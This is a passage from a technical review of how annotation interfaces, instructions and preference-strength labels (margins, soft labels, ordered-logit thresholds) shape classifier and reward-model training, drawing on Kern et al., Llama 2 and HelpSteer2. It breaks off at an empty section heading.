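Balagopalan and colleagues changed the question, whereas Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, kept the question and its definitions the same and changed only how the screens presented it. They randomly assigned 917 American annotators to one of five layouts. Each person labelled up to 50 tweets for hate speech and for offensive language, and a tweet could be both. All five groups read the same tutorial, which included the definitions and examples. In each layout, three annotators labelled each of the same 3,000 tweets.

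| What annotators did | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled both on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| For each tweet, hate speech and then offensive language | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| For each tweet, offensive language and then hate speech | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 59.0% | 31.8% |

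Annotators who had everything on one screen used both labels least. Kern and colleagues suspect that this layout is the most common in practice, because it needs the fewest clicks. Some annotators may have ticked one box and moved on even when both applied. Seeing the categories side by side may also have made them focus on the difference between the two. The experiment can't separate these explanations, partly because the hate-speech option always came first.

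Annotators who went through all their tweets twice, once for each label, used the second label less often than people who started with that label. Kern and colleagues suspect fatigue. Beck's (2025) dissertation, *Improving Annotation Quality*, summarises a follow-up study in which annotators became slightly less likely to call a tweet hateful or offensive as they went on.

In an earlier experiment, Beck, Eckman, Chew and Kreuter varied the structure of a similar task and found a larger effect of question order (*Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights*, 2022). According to Kern and colleagues, annotators who answered the hate-speech question first labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech and 35.4% as offensive, leaving 18% with neither label. Annotators who answered the offensive-language question first labelled 39.3% as hate speech and 33.8% as offensive, leaving 27% with neither.

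Saving effort may explain part of this. Slides on the experiment by Eckman, Beck and colleagues (2022), *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights*, show that the second question appeared only after certain answers. Annotators could skip it by answering "yes" when the hate speech question came first, or "no" when the offensive language question came first. Kern and colleagues always asked both questions, so annotators could not save work by choosing a particular answer. Swapping the order of the two questions for each tweet changed the share of hate-speech labels by only 1.4 points, compared with 7.3 in the earlier experiment. The two experiments also differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

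The order of the tweets had an even larger effect. In the preliminary results on the slides, annotators called a group of moderately hateful tweets hate speech 51% of the time if they had just seen milder ones, and 33% of the time if they had just seen worse ones. This is a contrast effect, in which judgements shift away from the earlier items rather than towards them, as they would with anchoring. An annotator who has just read several poor responses may likewise overrate a mediocre one. Such errors should largely cancel out if each annotator sees the items in a different random order, but they add up if everyone sees the same order.

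### What the retrained models learned

Kern and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on the labels from each layout. They used 2,250 tweets for training and 750 for testing, and repeated the training ten times. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of tweets with a label that the model identifies correctly and the percentage of tweets without it that the model identifies correctly. Random guessing scores 50%.

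The models for offensive language scored between 77.2% and 80.2% on test labels from all five layouts combined, and the one-screen layout produced the lowest score. The models for hate speech scored between 68.1% and 70.4%, and the lowest score came from the layout that asked about offensive language first for each tweet. Differences of two or three points are easy to overlook, although engineers often work hard for gains of that size.

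Some test sets were harder to predict than others, whichever layout had supplied the training labels. Offensive-language labels from the one-screen layout were harder than average to predict, while hate-speech labels from the same layout were the easiest. If models trained on different layouts had learned different concepts of hate speech, each should have been best at predicting labels from its own layout, but this did not happen. The layout seems to have affected how predictable the labels were more than which concept the models learned.

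The use of balanced accuracy may also have hidden an advantage. Most tweets in the data are not hate speech, so this measure gives each hateful tweet more weight than each non-hateful one. A model that learned to flag slightly more tweets can therefore score higher on every test set, including those whose annotators flagged few.

For hate speech, the models' predictions differed less between layouts than the annotators' majority labels did. Kern and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. Alpha between layouts was only 0.48 to 0.60 for the majority labels, but 0.75 to 0.84 for the predictions of the five hate-speech models. With three annotators per tweet, many majority labels depend on one person's uncertain judgment, and training a model on thousands of labels averages out much of this noise.

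For offensive language, the four models trained on labels from the two-step layouts agreed with one another at 0.86 or more, but with the model from the one-screen layout at only 0.68 to 0.75. Training thus removed much of the scattered disagreement but kept the difference between the one-screen and two-step layouts, as Reidsma and Carletta's simulation of careless coders would suggest.

Language models that label text are also sensitive to layout, but not in the same way as people. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) gave the same 3,000 tweets to seven language models under 12 task designs. Labelling both categories together lowered people's use of the offensive label by 6.0 points but raised the models' use of it by 2.7. Putting six tweets in one prompt lowered the models' use of the label by 5.9 points.

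The shares of tweets that the models labeled offensive and hateful also varied more between designs than people's did, with standard deviations of 4.6 and 5.1 points for the models and 3.3 and 2.7 for people. Yet six of the seven models gave consistent labels when they repeated the task under one design, so repetition alone would have made their labels look trustworthy. Reiter and colleagues didn't train a classifier on these labels, but their results suggest that a developer who tests a layout on people can't assume an AI judge will respond to it the same way.

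### Examples and wording inside the instructions

The strongest evidence that examples shape data comes from people who write items instead of judging them. After finding that crowdworkers copy the phrasing of sample questions, Parmar and colleagues asked ten graduate students to write questions with and without examples. When the students saw examples, 68% of their questions about the duration of events contained "how long", compared with 38% when they didn't. For another task, 32% of questions followed the pattern "What is the name" with examples and 8% without.

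They also measured the effect on trained models using F1, which scores how well a model's answer matches the correct one. Across seven benchmarks, models trained only on questions with the examples' phrasing averaged 55.9 on new questions with that phrasing and 42.2 on other questions. The gap was widest on DROP, a test of reasoning with numbers, where the scores were 75.7 and 31.8. After training on all the questions, the model did slightly better on the other DROP questions than on those with the examples' phrasing, so the other questions weren't inherently harder.

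Training on the full datasets shrank the average gap to 4 points, and larger models had smaller gaps. A narrow set of examples therefore does the most harm when it leaves the model with few other cases to learn from. In preference data, this could happen if a guideline for writing prompts illustrated "a difficult request" only with programming questions, because the reward model would then be trained on few difficult requests of any other kind.

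Examples of finished labels, by contrast, show annotators how to judge. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, asked crowdworkers to mark the words that supported a given answer, such as the words that made a film review positive. They wrote seven versions of the instructions and used each on 100 film reviews and 100 common-sense questions. Two versions differed only in their four worked examples, which marked single key words in one version and whole phrases in the other.

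For the film reviews, workers marked 32% of the words when the instructions had no examples, 36% when the same instructions included single-word examples, and 45% when they included phrases. The examples didn't make workers agree more with one another. They shifted how much the group marked overall, and a larger dataset can't remove a shift that the workers share.

A more exact definition told workers to mark a word if removing it would make them less confident in the answer. With this instruction, they marked only 21% of the words in the film reviews and agreed with one another more than under any other instruction. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter had known of no research on whether clearer wording improves labels, and this experiment offers some evidence that it can. The evidence is limited because the pattern of agreement didn't hold for the common-sense questions, where workers already agreed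 fairly well, and because agreement doesn't prove that workers marked the right words.

Small changes to vague instructions had no consistent effect. It made little difference whether annotators had to find words that "support" an answer or words that are "critical for predicting" it, or whether the instructions said "words" or "parts". The annotators evidently didn't notice the distinctions the researchers had in mind. Guidelines that rely on such a distinction would need to define it.

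Chiang and Lee used these labels to grade five methods for working out which words a classifier relies on, not to train a model. Integrated Gradients ranked first when the labels came from the exact definition and third when they came from the phrase examples, so the instructions for the test labels changed which method looked best. The same could happen with reward models, because developers often choose between them by their scores on human judgements that someone else collected under another guideline.

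Instructions can also specify which facts annotators should consider. Beck describes a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, who found that models rated statements in African American English as more toxic than other statements. In an experiment, annotators labeled fewer statements as toxic when instructed to consider the dialect and the writer's racial or ethnic background. Instructions may therefore change the labels without changing the definition of "toxic", by changing what annotators think a writer means.

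### From classifiers to reward models

These researchers trained only classifiers and question-answering systems. None of these models scored a language model's responses, and nobody used them to train one. Skywork-Reward-V2 and AIR come closer to a direct test because they retrain reward models after adding guidelines. Which of the classifier findings apply to a reward model depends on how it learns.

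Of the types of reward model, a regression model is the most similar to a classifier, since both learn to predict a label for one item at a time. If annotators report features when the developer wanted verdicts, it should become harsher, as Balagopalan and colleagues' classifiers did. When annotators compare two responses instead, harshness that applies equally to both cancels out. But in Balagopalan and colleagues' data, the gap between feature labels and verdicts was mostly larger for doubtful items, so it would not cancel when one response is doubtful and the other is clearly acceptable.

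Suppose a guideline bans unsafe medical advice, and annotators judge a detailed answer about drug doses and a short answer that only recommends seeing a doctor. When asked whether each answer mentions doses that could be dangerous, 50% flag the detailed answer and 5% flag the short one. When asked whether each answer breaks the rule, 30% flag the detailed answer and 5% flag the short one. If a developer subtracts these percentages from a helpfulness score, the detailed answer loses 45 more points than the short one under the first question and 25 more under the second. If the detailed answer is 35 points more helpful, it therefore scores lower than the short one under the first question and higher under the second.

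Rubric checklists resemble the factual version of the task, because a formula turns the answers into a verdict. If the pattern holds, a checklist of faults will penalise borderline responses more than an annotator who judges the whole response would. A checklist of merits might instead give credit too easily, because a doubtful "yes" counts in the response's favour. Neither prediction follows directly from the experiment, which tested only rules about violations.

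Tests on labels collected under the same guideline won't reveal such effects, as with Reidsma and Carletta's careless coders. Kern and colleagues recommend varying the layout during label collection, so that the test set is more varied and no single layout sets the standard. A reward model developer could have a second group of annotators judge a few hundred held-out pairs under a different wording of the guideline. If the two groups prefer different responses, the developer can read those pairs and decide which wording expresses what they meant.

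## Llama 2: turning "slightly better" and "significantly better" into reward differences

Meta released Llama 2, a family of language models, in July 2023 with an unusually detailed account of its preference data. Annotators chose the better of two responses and picked a label for how much better it was. Meta's researchers gave each label a number and added it to the reward model's loss. The annotators never said how far apart "slightly better" and "significantly better" were, so the researchers had to decide.

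### Four labels under two guidelines

In the task described in Meta's report *Llama 2* (2023), an annotator wrote a prompt, read responses from two versions of the model and had to choose one response. The annotator then labeled the chosen response "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/unsure". Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons this way in 14 weekly batches.

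Meta gave annotators separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety. Instructions for making a bomb can be both helpful and unsafe, and a single guideline would have left each annotator to weigh one against the other. For safety, Meta told annotators to focus on adversarial prompts, which try to draw out unsafe answers. Annotators also recorded which responses were safe. Meta then excluded pairs from the reward model's training data if the annotator had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, because its researchers believed that people would prefer the safer response.

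Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. On held-out helpfulness comparisons labeled "significantly better", the helpfulness model agreed with the annotators 80.7% of the time and the safety model 64.6%. On safety comparisons with the same label, the safety model agreed 94.3% of the time and the helpfulness model 89.9%. Rewards therefore differed along with the guidelines, but the prompts also differed, each model was trained on its own mixture of datasets, and the safety model had an extra term in its loss, so these gaps don't measure the effect of the guidelines alone.

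The labels were clearly informative, since the helpfulness model agreed with annotators more often when they chose a stronger label. It agreed with 80.7% of "significantly better" choices, 67.5% of "better", 60.9% of "slightly better" and 54.7% of "negligibly better/unsure", where guessing would give 50%. As Llama 2 improved, "negligibly better/unsure" became much more common and "significantly better" became rarer. If annotators had kept "significantly better" for the widest gaps they had recently seen, its share should have stayed roughly constant, so the words seem to have had some fixed meaning. This shift also meant that comparisons between the best responses mostly carried the weakest labels.

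### A margin for each label

Meta kept the Bradley-Terry loss but subtracted a margin m from d, the reward of the chosen response minus the reward of the rejected one:

loss = −log σ(d − m)

The researchers tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the four labels, and a smaller set of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. With a margin of 3, a chosen response that scores 3 points higher than the rejected one gets the same loss as a tie would without a margin. UltraRM, another reward model, multiplies the margin by a coefficient, according to *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025). In an example from Lambert, the margin is the difference between the two responses' individual ratings, so ratings of 5 and 2 give a margin of 3.

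The slope of the loss determines how strongly one comparison pushes the two rewards apart. Its size, the gradient weight, is σ(m − d). Suppose the reward difference d is currently 2 and the annotator chooses "significantly better". The margin m is then 3, and the weight is σ(1), or 0.73. Now suppose the developer replaces "significantly better" with the stricter "overwhelmingly better", and the annotator chooses "better" instead. The margin drops to 2 and the weight to 0.50, so training pushes the rewards for the same two responses apart about a third less strongly. Without a margin, the weight would be 0.12 under either label.

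Margins also change the reward differences that the model learns. Suppose three out of four annotators prefer response A to response B, and everyone on both sides calls their choice "slightly better". Without a margin, the loss is lowest at a reward difference of log 3, or 1.10, which corresponds to a 75% chance that someone prefers A. With a margin of 1, the lowest point moves to 1.78. If everyone says "better" instead, the margin is 2 and the lowest point moves to 2.71, which in the Bradley-Terry model would mean that 94% of people prefer A. The reward difference then depends on the labels annotators chose and the margins the developer assigned to them, as well as on how many people prefer A.

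In Meta's test, the margins helped a little. Accuracy on "significantly better" pairs rose from 79.1% without a margin to 80.4% with the small set and 80.7% with the large one. Accuracy across all labels was 62.5%, 63.0% and 62.9%, respectively. The large margins slightly lowered accuracy on the most similar pairs. They also split the reward model's scores into a high group and a low group, and Meta's researchers warned that the language model's later training can be sensitive to such changes in the score distribution.

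Meta did not test different spacings between the labels. The small margins are the large ones divided by three, so both sets put "better" halfway between "slightly better" and "significantly better". Lantz's business students didn't see the steps of an agreement scale as equal, and annotators may not see these steps as equal either.

The gain may have been small because plain comparisons already contain information about preference strength, as *ResponseRank* (2025) argues. If people agree more often when the gap between two responses is wider, a Bradley-Terry model learns a larger reward difference for those pairs without any strength label.

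*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 because its benefit shrank as the data grew. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta also merged "significantly better" with "better" and discarded pairs with weaker labels, although annotators still had to choose among four labels. The weakest label had changed from "negligibly better/unsure" to "marginally better". The old label covered annotators who couldn't decide, but the new one doesn't clearly do so, so Meta may well have collected different kinds of pairs for the two versions.

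### Weights and soft labels

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Nvidia's researchers used a scaled loss, which multiplies the plain loss by the strength of the preference:

loss = −m · log σ(d), with m = 3, 2 or 1

One "significantly better" comparison then counts as much as three "slightly better" ones, which matters when annotators disagree. Suppose half the annotators find A significantly better and the other half find B slightly better. The plain loss is lowest at a reward difference of 0. The scaled loss weights the votes three to one in favour of A, so it is lowest at log 3, or 1.10. No annotator said that the stronger opinion should count three times as much, though it seems reasonable that it should count for more.

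Soft labels turn each label into a probability p that the chosen response really is the better one:

loss = −p · log σ(d) − (1 − p) · log σ(−d)

*Beyond Binary Preferences* attributes this method to Apple's 2024 report on its language models and gives 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as example probabilities for four labels. For a label with probability p, the loss is lowest when the reward difference is log(p/(1 − p)), so these labels correspond to differences of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. Although the probabilities are evenly spaced, going from "better" to "significantly better" adds 1.21 to the reward difference, almost twice as much as going from "slightly better" to "better".

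Soft labels set a target for the reward difference. If the difference exceeds the target, training pulls the rewards back together, which does not happen with margins or weights. The table shows what each loss does to a pair whose rewards differ by 2. Positive numbers mean that training pushes the rewards apart, and negative numbers mean that it pulls them together.

| Loss | Numbers for the top two labels | Push with "significantly better" | Push with "better" |
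|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | none | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Margin | 3 and 2 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Scaled | 3 and 2 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Soft labels | 0.95 and 0.85 | 0.07 | −0.03 |

If a stricter definition of the top label moves this pair down to "better", the margin and scaled losses therefore push less strongly to widen the reward difference, and the soft-label loss pushes to narrow it.

Soft labels may help partly because they penalize large reward differences, regardless of what the annotators' words add. The soft-label loss equals the plain loss plus (1 − p) · d, a penalty that grows with the reward difference d. *GRAM* (2025) uses this penalty with the same p for every pair, a technique called label smoothing, and found it critical for training its reward models. Testing whether the words themselves help would require comparing soft labels with fixed smoothing of about the same average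 strength.

### Learning the thresholds from the data

With each of these losses, the developer chooses the spacing between labels. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the spacing during training, using the ordered logit model, a standard statistical model for answers in ordered categories.

The model treats a judgement as the reward difference plus a random error. The label depends on which thresholds the result falls between. With three strengths in each direction and "about the same" in the middle, there are seven labels and six thresholds. If the labels work the same way in both directions, the negative thresholds mirror the positive ones, and training has to find only three numbers, t1, t2 and t3. The probabilities of the top two labels are

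P("significantly better") = σ(d − t3)

P("better") = σ(t3 − d) − σ(t2 − d)

Suppose the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, and the reward difference is 2. The top label then has a probability of σ(−1), or 0.27, and the next label has 0.35. If stricter wording moves the last threshold to 4, the top label's probability falls to 0.12 and the next label's rises to 0.50.

| Label | Probability with last threshold at 3 | Probability with last threshold at 4 |
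|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Better | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Slightly better | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| About the same | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Other response better, by any amount | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The three lower rows do not change, so training can distinguish stricter wording from a smaller gap in quality. If the gap had shrunk, more annotators would also have said "slightly better", called the pair a tie or chosen the other response. But if the last threshold were fixed at 3, a 12% share of top labels would, taken alone, suggest a difference of 1 instead of 2.

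For the top label, the ordered-logit loss is −log σ(d − t3), which is the margin loss with a learned threshold in place of the margin. For "better", the margin loss keeps falling as the difference grows, but the ordered-logit loss is lowest when the difference is midway between the thresholds (2.25 in this example). It rises beyond that because the annotator did not choose "significantly better".

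The ordered-logit model assumes that a single number, the reward difference, explains both which response people prefer and by how much. If two answers are identical except that one contains a typo, nearly everyone would prefer the clean one and call it only slightly better. With thresholds at 0.5 and 1.5, the model can never give "slightly better" a probability above 24%, so it can't describe this pair. Margins, weights and soft labels don't solve the problem, because they too must fit one reward difference to both how consistently people choose a response and how much better they find it.

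### Why the top label has no upper bound

"Better" has a threshold on each side, but "significantly better" has one only below it. Clearly better and vastly better responses therefore get the same label, as they would at the top of a rating scale. With the last threshold at 3, the loss for the top label is 0.31 at a reward difference of 4 and about 0.001 at a difference of 10. Because the label sets no upper limit, training can always lower this loss by increasing the difference.

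The thresholds can grow without limit too. Suppose a pair labeled "better" has a reward difference of 2.25, midway between thresholds of 1.5 and 3. The model gives this label a probability of 0.36. If all rewards and thresholds double, the probability rises to 0.64, and if they grow tenfold it exceeds 0.99. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that whenever every training pair lies between the right thresholds, multiplying all rewards and thresholds by a number above 1 lowers the loss, so no finite solution is best. Pairs on the wrong side of a threshold counteract this growth because their loss increases with the scale, but a large network can fit most of its training data, leaving few such pairs.

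They therefore add a penalty to the loss, equal to λ times the sum of the squared thresholds. With λ at 0, the thresholds kept growing throughout training, and the outermost ones grew the most. With λ at 0.1 or 1, the thresholds settled, the innermost ones first. The penalty also limits the rewards, because the reward difference for each pair has to stay between its thresholds.

The penalty makes it harder to infer what the labels mean from the thresholds, because the thresholds depend partly on λ. Since the penalty is on squares, it most strongly shrinks the largest threshold, which is the one just below the top label. A developer who wanted to compare two wordings would have to use the same λ for both and look at how the thresholds change.

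### How the losses compare in practice

Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models from three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used HelpSteer2 and its successor HelpSteer3, which both contain human comparisons on a seven-level scale. The table gives the average accuracy on RewardBench.

| Training data and base model | Margin | Scaled | Soft labels | Ordered logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
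| HelpSteer2, Llama | 80.2% | 75.7% | 72.2% | 84.3% |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 74.9% | 80.0% | 69.4% | 77.9% |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 76.8% | 78.1% | 80.7% | 76.8% |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 77.1% | 78.1% | 80.5% | 80.7% |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 72.7% | 75.6% | 69.9% | 74.9% |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 70.7% | 73.0% | 70.0% | 76.4% |

Ordered logit with mirrored thresholds came first in three of these six rows and in four of six on RM-Bench, another test of reward models. The best older loss varied by base model. Each result comes from one random seed, so chance may explain some of the differences. Learning the positive and negative thresholds separately usually did worse than mirroring them, which suggests that annotators used the labels similarly for both responses.

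The advantage over a plain Bradley-Terry model is clearer. With Llama as the base model and HelpSteer2 as the data, the ordered-logit model ranked 282 RewardBench pairs wrongly, compared with 433 for the plain model. When the ordered-logit model was wrong, it scored the worse response higher by 0.50 points on average, compared with 3.83 for the plain model. Its largest error was about 2.5 points, compared with about 20 for the plain model.

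The size of the errors is weaker evidence than their number, because errors are measured in each model's own reward units, and the penalty on thresholds keeps all of the ordered-logit model's rewards small. Doubling every reward in a model would double the size of its errors without changing any rankings. A fair comparison would divide each error by the typical difference in reward between responses in that model.

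The ordered-logit model also predicted the annotators' labels better. On 448 held-out comparisons from HelpSteer2, it got the exact label right 30% of the time and came within one level 73% of the time. The researchers then fitted thresholds to reward models already trained with the margin, scaled and soft-label losses. The best of these got the exact label right 16% of the time and came within one level 49% of the time. Thresholds seem to help most when the rewards can adjust to them during training.

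### When all the labels move

If the thresholds can move, a general change in how annotators use the labels should reduce accuracy only slightly. Afsharrad and colleagues tested this by shifting labels by one level and retraining the ordered-logit model. Average accuracy on RewardBench was 84.3% with the original labels, 82.8% with a quarter of the labels shifted, 82.9% with half, 80.8% with three quarters and 84.6% with all of them. Accuracy on RM-Bench was 65.4% with the original labels and between 64.7% and 67.3% with shifted labels.

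This is the strongest experimental evidence that a reward model can absorb a uniform change of wording, and it includes retraining a reward model on the changed labels. It doesn't quite test wording, though, because the researchers moved each comparison's label up or down at random, even though they call the shift systematic. A "better" became "significantly better" half of the time and "slightly better" the other half, so the changes largely cancel out. They also never turn the losing response into the winner, although a slight preference can become a tie and a tie can become a slight preference.

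A stricter top label would move judgements in one direction only. In theory, the ordered-logit model should handle that as well. If every annotator raises the last threshold from 3 to 4, training can learn the new threshold and leave the reward difference at 2. A plain Bradley-Terry model would be unaffected as long as the same responses won. The margin loss can't adjust to the change, because the developer sets its margins and training doesn't alter them.

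Learned thresholds help less when annotators differ in strictness. Suppose the threshold for the top label is 2 for lenient annotators and 4 for strict ones. For a pair with a reward difference of 2, the lenient annotators choose the top label 50% of the time and the strict ones 12%. If both groups judge the same kinds of prompts, one shared threshold is a tolerable compromise. But if the strict annotators are doctors who judge most of the medical prompts, the model will fit their scarce top labels by learning smaller reward differences between medical answers. Separate thresholds for each annotator could correct this if each one judges enough pairs.

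Thresholds also can't correct for wording that changes which attribute counts. Suppose a new guideline reserves "significantly better" for pairs in which the losing response contains a factual error, so annotators stop using the label for answers that are much clearer or better organised. The threshold now depends on how the responses differ, which a single number can't express. The reward model will learn larger differences for accuracy and smaller ones for clarity. If the guideline also changes which response wins, the reward difference itself changes, and a threshold model will learn the changed difference too.

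### Whether finer levels are worth collecting

Annotators need extra time to rate how strongly they prefer a response. Liu and colleagues prove that these ratings are worth the extra time under an assumption they call the wisdom of the crowd. Each label stands for a number between 0 and 1, and the average of these numbers over annotators must equal the share of people who prefer response A to response B. For example, suppose the labels are 1 for A, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for B. If 80% of people prefer A, the assumption holds when 60% of annotators choose A and 40% choose a tie.

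Under this assumption, finer labels don't change any reward model's expected loss and only reduce the noise around it. More data also reduces noise, so finer labels should help most when data is scarce. This fits Meta's experience that the margin helped less as its dataset grew, although Meta used a different loss.

Liu and colleagues then trained small reward models on the same pairs, using labels with two, three or five levels. On RewardBench, a Llama model with about a billion parameters scored 76.7% with two levels, 80.2% with three and 81.0% with five. A Gemma model with about two billion parameters scored 82.4% with two levels and 85.8% with either three or five. Most of the gain came from adding a middle option. The labels came from a much larger reward model, not from human annotators, and the researchers converted that model's scores into labels in a way that satisfies their assumption.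 The experiment therefore shows how much finer labels can help if annotators use them as the theory requires, but it doesn't test whether annotators use them that way.

To bring annotators closer to the theory, they propose defining the labels in the guideline. "Slightly better" would mean that 75% of the population prefers the response, and the developer could use 0.75 directly in the soft-label loss. Annotators would then have to guess what other people think, and this definition can be far from the ordinary meaning of "slightly better", as the answer with the typo shows. If annotators ignored the definition and used the label for pairs that only 60% of people would agree on, the model would learn a reward difference of 1.10 instead of the correct 0.41.

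Kagrecha and colleagues studied answers from real people but did not train a reward model. Their method for combining five-point answers reduced the number of raters needed by 44%, but by only 29% with losses closer to those used for reward models. The method first needs extra answers to learn from, so in their worked example the total number of ratings falls by only 20%, from 200,000 to 160,000. They attribute the reduction to raters differing in harshness. If a rater is known to be harsh, the exact score indicates how positive other people are likely to be, and this information is lost in a yes-or-no answer. Their data came from 39 crowdworkers in Thailand who answered questions about social attitudes, so the figures may not carry over to judgements of model responses.

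Graded comparisons have also beaten binary ones in reward learning where people compare behaviours instead of texts. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Wilde and colleagues for this. Alternatives to the plain Bradley-Terry loss may help less when the data records only which response won. *Skywork-Reward* (2024), whose comparisons had no strength labels, got its best results from that loss.

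A developer with such data can still estimate the strength of each preference. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, 2024) trained ten reward models on the same Anthropic comparisons in different random orders, and used the average difference in reward between the two responses as their estimate. GPT-4 agreed with the original annotators on 95.6% of the 500 strongest validation pairs, but on only 54.4% of those with an estimated strength near zero. For about a quarter of the training pairs, the ten models on average favoured the response the annotator rejected.

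The researchers corrected the labels that looked wrong, softened the doubtful ones and set each margin by the estimated strength of the preference. They report that the language model then trained more stably and gave better results, so their evidence covers the language model as well as the reward model. The method doesn't depend on how annotators interpret "slightly better", because they don't have to use that label. It can't remove a preference that the guideline gave to all the annotators, because all ten models learned from the same labels.

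## HelpSteer2: the same answers rated singly and compared in pairs

Before choosing margins or thresholds, a developer has to decide whether to collect comparisons at all. Nvidia's HelpSteer2 dataset helps with that decision because its annotators both rated and compared the same responses. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) released the ratings in June, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang and colleagues, 2024) added the comparisons in October.

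### What the annotators read

Nvidia hired about 1,000 American annotators through the company Scale AI. Given a prompt and two responses, they rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Then they compared the two, choosing one of the seven preference options. At least three people judged almost every pair.

On HelpSteer2's helpfulness scale, 4 meant perfectly helpful, 3 mostly helpful and 0 not helpful. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the next dataset, used a scale from 1 to 5. A 5 is "extremely helpful and completely aligned with the spirit" of the request, a 4 has "some room for improvement", a 3 "misses the overall goal" in some way, a 2 is "still usable and helpful in a small way", and a 1 "completely missed the essence of what the user wanted". These anchors measure a response against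 the request, so once a response does everything the user asked, a better one can't score higher.

The guidelines for comparisons changed more between the two datasets.

| Label | HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer3 |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | "minor or a matter of personal preference", with no difference in correctness or following instructions | Minor or personal, with helpfulness ratings at most 1 point apart |
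| Better | "clearly better", for example when the worse response is still appropriate | Clearly better "but not by a very large margin", with ratings 1 or 2 points apart |
| Much better | For example, "one answer is correct and the other isn't" | For example, one is entirely correct and the other "contains a major mistake", with ratings at least 2 points apart |
| Neither response is valid | Only for "egregious issues" | Only for egregious issues, with both responses rated 1 or 2 |

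In HelpSteer2, one wrong date in an answer was arguably enough for annotators to call the other answer "much better", but HelpSteer3 no longer allows that label for a minor error. HelpSteer3 also ties the strength of a preference to the ratings. Annotators who give both responses a 5 can call one only slightly better, even if they find it much clearer. The comparison can still break a tie in the ratings, but it can no longer show a large difference between the tied responses.

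The order of priorities also changed, from following instructions first, then correctness, formatting and clarity in HelpSteer2, to overall helpfulness first in HelpSteer3. In both datasets, annotators who considered two responses tied had to rate the shorter one slightly better. This rule breaks ties consistently, but the reward model can't distinguish a tie broken this way from a real slight preference.

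### Where ratings and comparisons differ

The single ratings and pairwise preferences mostly agree. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings. The ratings differed by 3 or 4 points for 93.4% of strong preferences and by 1 point for 58.0% of slight preferences.

When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. About 27% of all pairs had equal ratings, so in roughly 12% of all pairs the comparisons separated responses that the ratings did not. In another 7.4%, the ratings differed but the preferences averaged out to a tie. Each format therefore captures some distinctions that the other misses, and comparisons capture somewhat more.

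Some of these extra distinctions may come from the tie-breaker. If every annotator sees a tie and follows the rule, the data shows a consistent preference for the shorter response. The tie-breaker probably doesn't explain most of them, because an AI classifier found that only 24% of the annotators' written explanations discussed length, while 61% discussed correctness.

The correlation of 0.90 is also higher than it would be for independent judgements, because the same people gave the ratings and the preferences in one sitting, with both responses in view. Nvidia chose this arrangement so that a much better response would also get a much higher rating.

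### What the filtering removed

Filtering raised Cohen's kappa from 0.489 to 0.878, and most of the increase came before the researchers removed ties. They had numbered the labels from −3 to 3, without a 0. They kept the three closest labels for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where even these were more than two points apart, which brought kappa to 0.843.

Together, these steps remove every pair on which the three remaining annotators disagree about the winner. The closest opposing labels, −1 and 1, are two points apart, so any stronger disagreement exceeds the limit. If the annotators split two to one between −1 and 1, their average rounds to 0, and the pair is also removed.

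Suppose three in four people slightly prefer response A to response B. Three random annotators all choose A 42% of the time, all choose B 1.6% of the time, and split the other 56% of the time. Filtering removes the splits, so A wins 96% of the remaining judgements rather than 75%. Across many such pairs, the reward difference that minimises the Bradley-Terry loss rises from log 3 (1.10) to log 27 (3.30).

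It also treats similar disagreements differently. If three annotators split two to one with slight preferences, it drops the pair. If five split three to two, the three closest labels all come from the majority, so it keeps the pair as if the annotators had been unanimous.

The removed pairs are probably not a random sample. The guideline describes slight differences as potentially a matter of taste, so annotators are likely to disagree about them often, such as when one response is concise and the other thorough, or when one is warmer in tone. Pairs in which one response has a factual error or misses an instruction are likely to be kept more often, so the reward model learns more about mistakes than about style.

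Filtering out disagreement among annotators improved scores on RewardBench. The best model scored 93.7% with the filtered data, 92.7% when the researchers restored the pairs with widely spread labels, and 92.3% when they also used all the labels instead of the closest three. On Chat-Hard, the part of the test that compares good responses with great ones, the scores were 85.7%, 84.2% and 82.2% respectively. But each RewardBench pair has a single designated winner, so these scores don't measure whether a model recognises when people would disagree.

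Agreement on HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after Wang and colleagues clarified edge cases in the guideline, removed unreliable annotators and kept only the ratings closest to one another. One clarification covered whether coherence ratings should take earlier turns of the conversation into account. Because these changes happened together, we can't tell how much the clearer guideline contributed. A final filter raised agreement to 0.791, by which point the researchers had discarded about half of all annotations.

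### Two responses at the top of the scale

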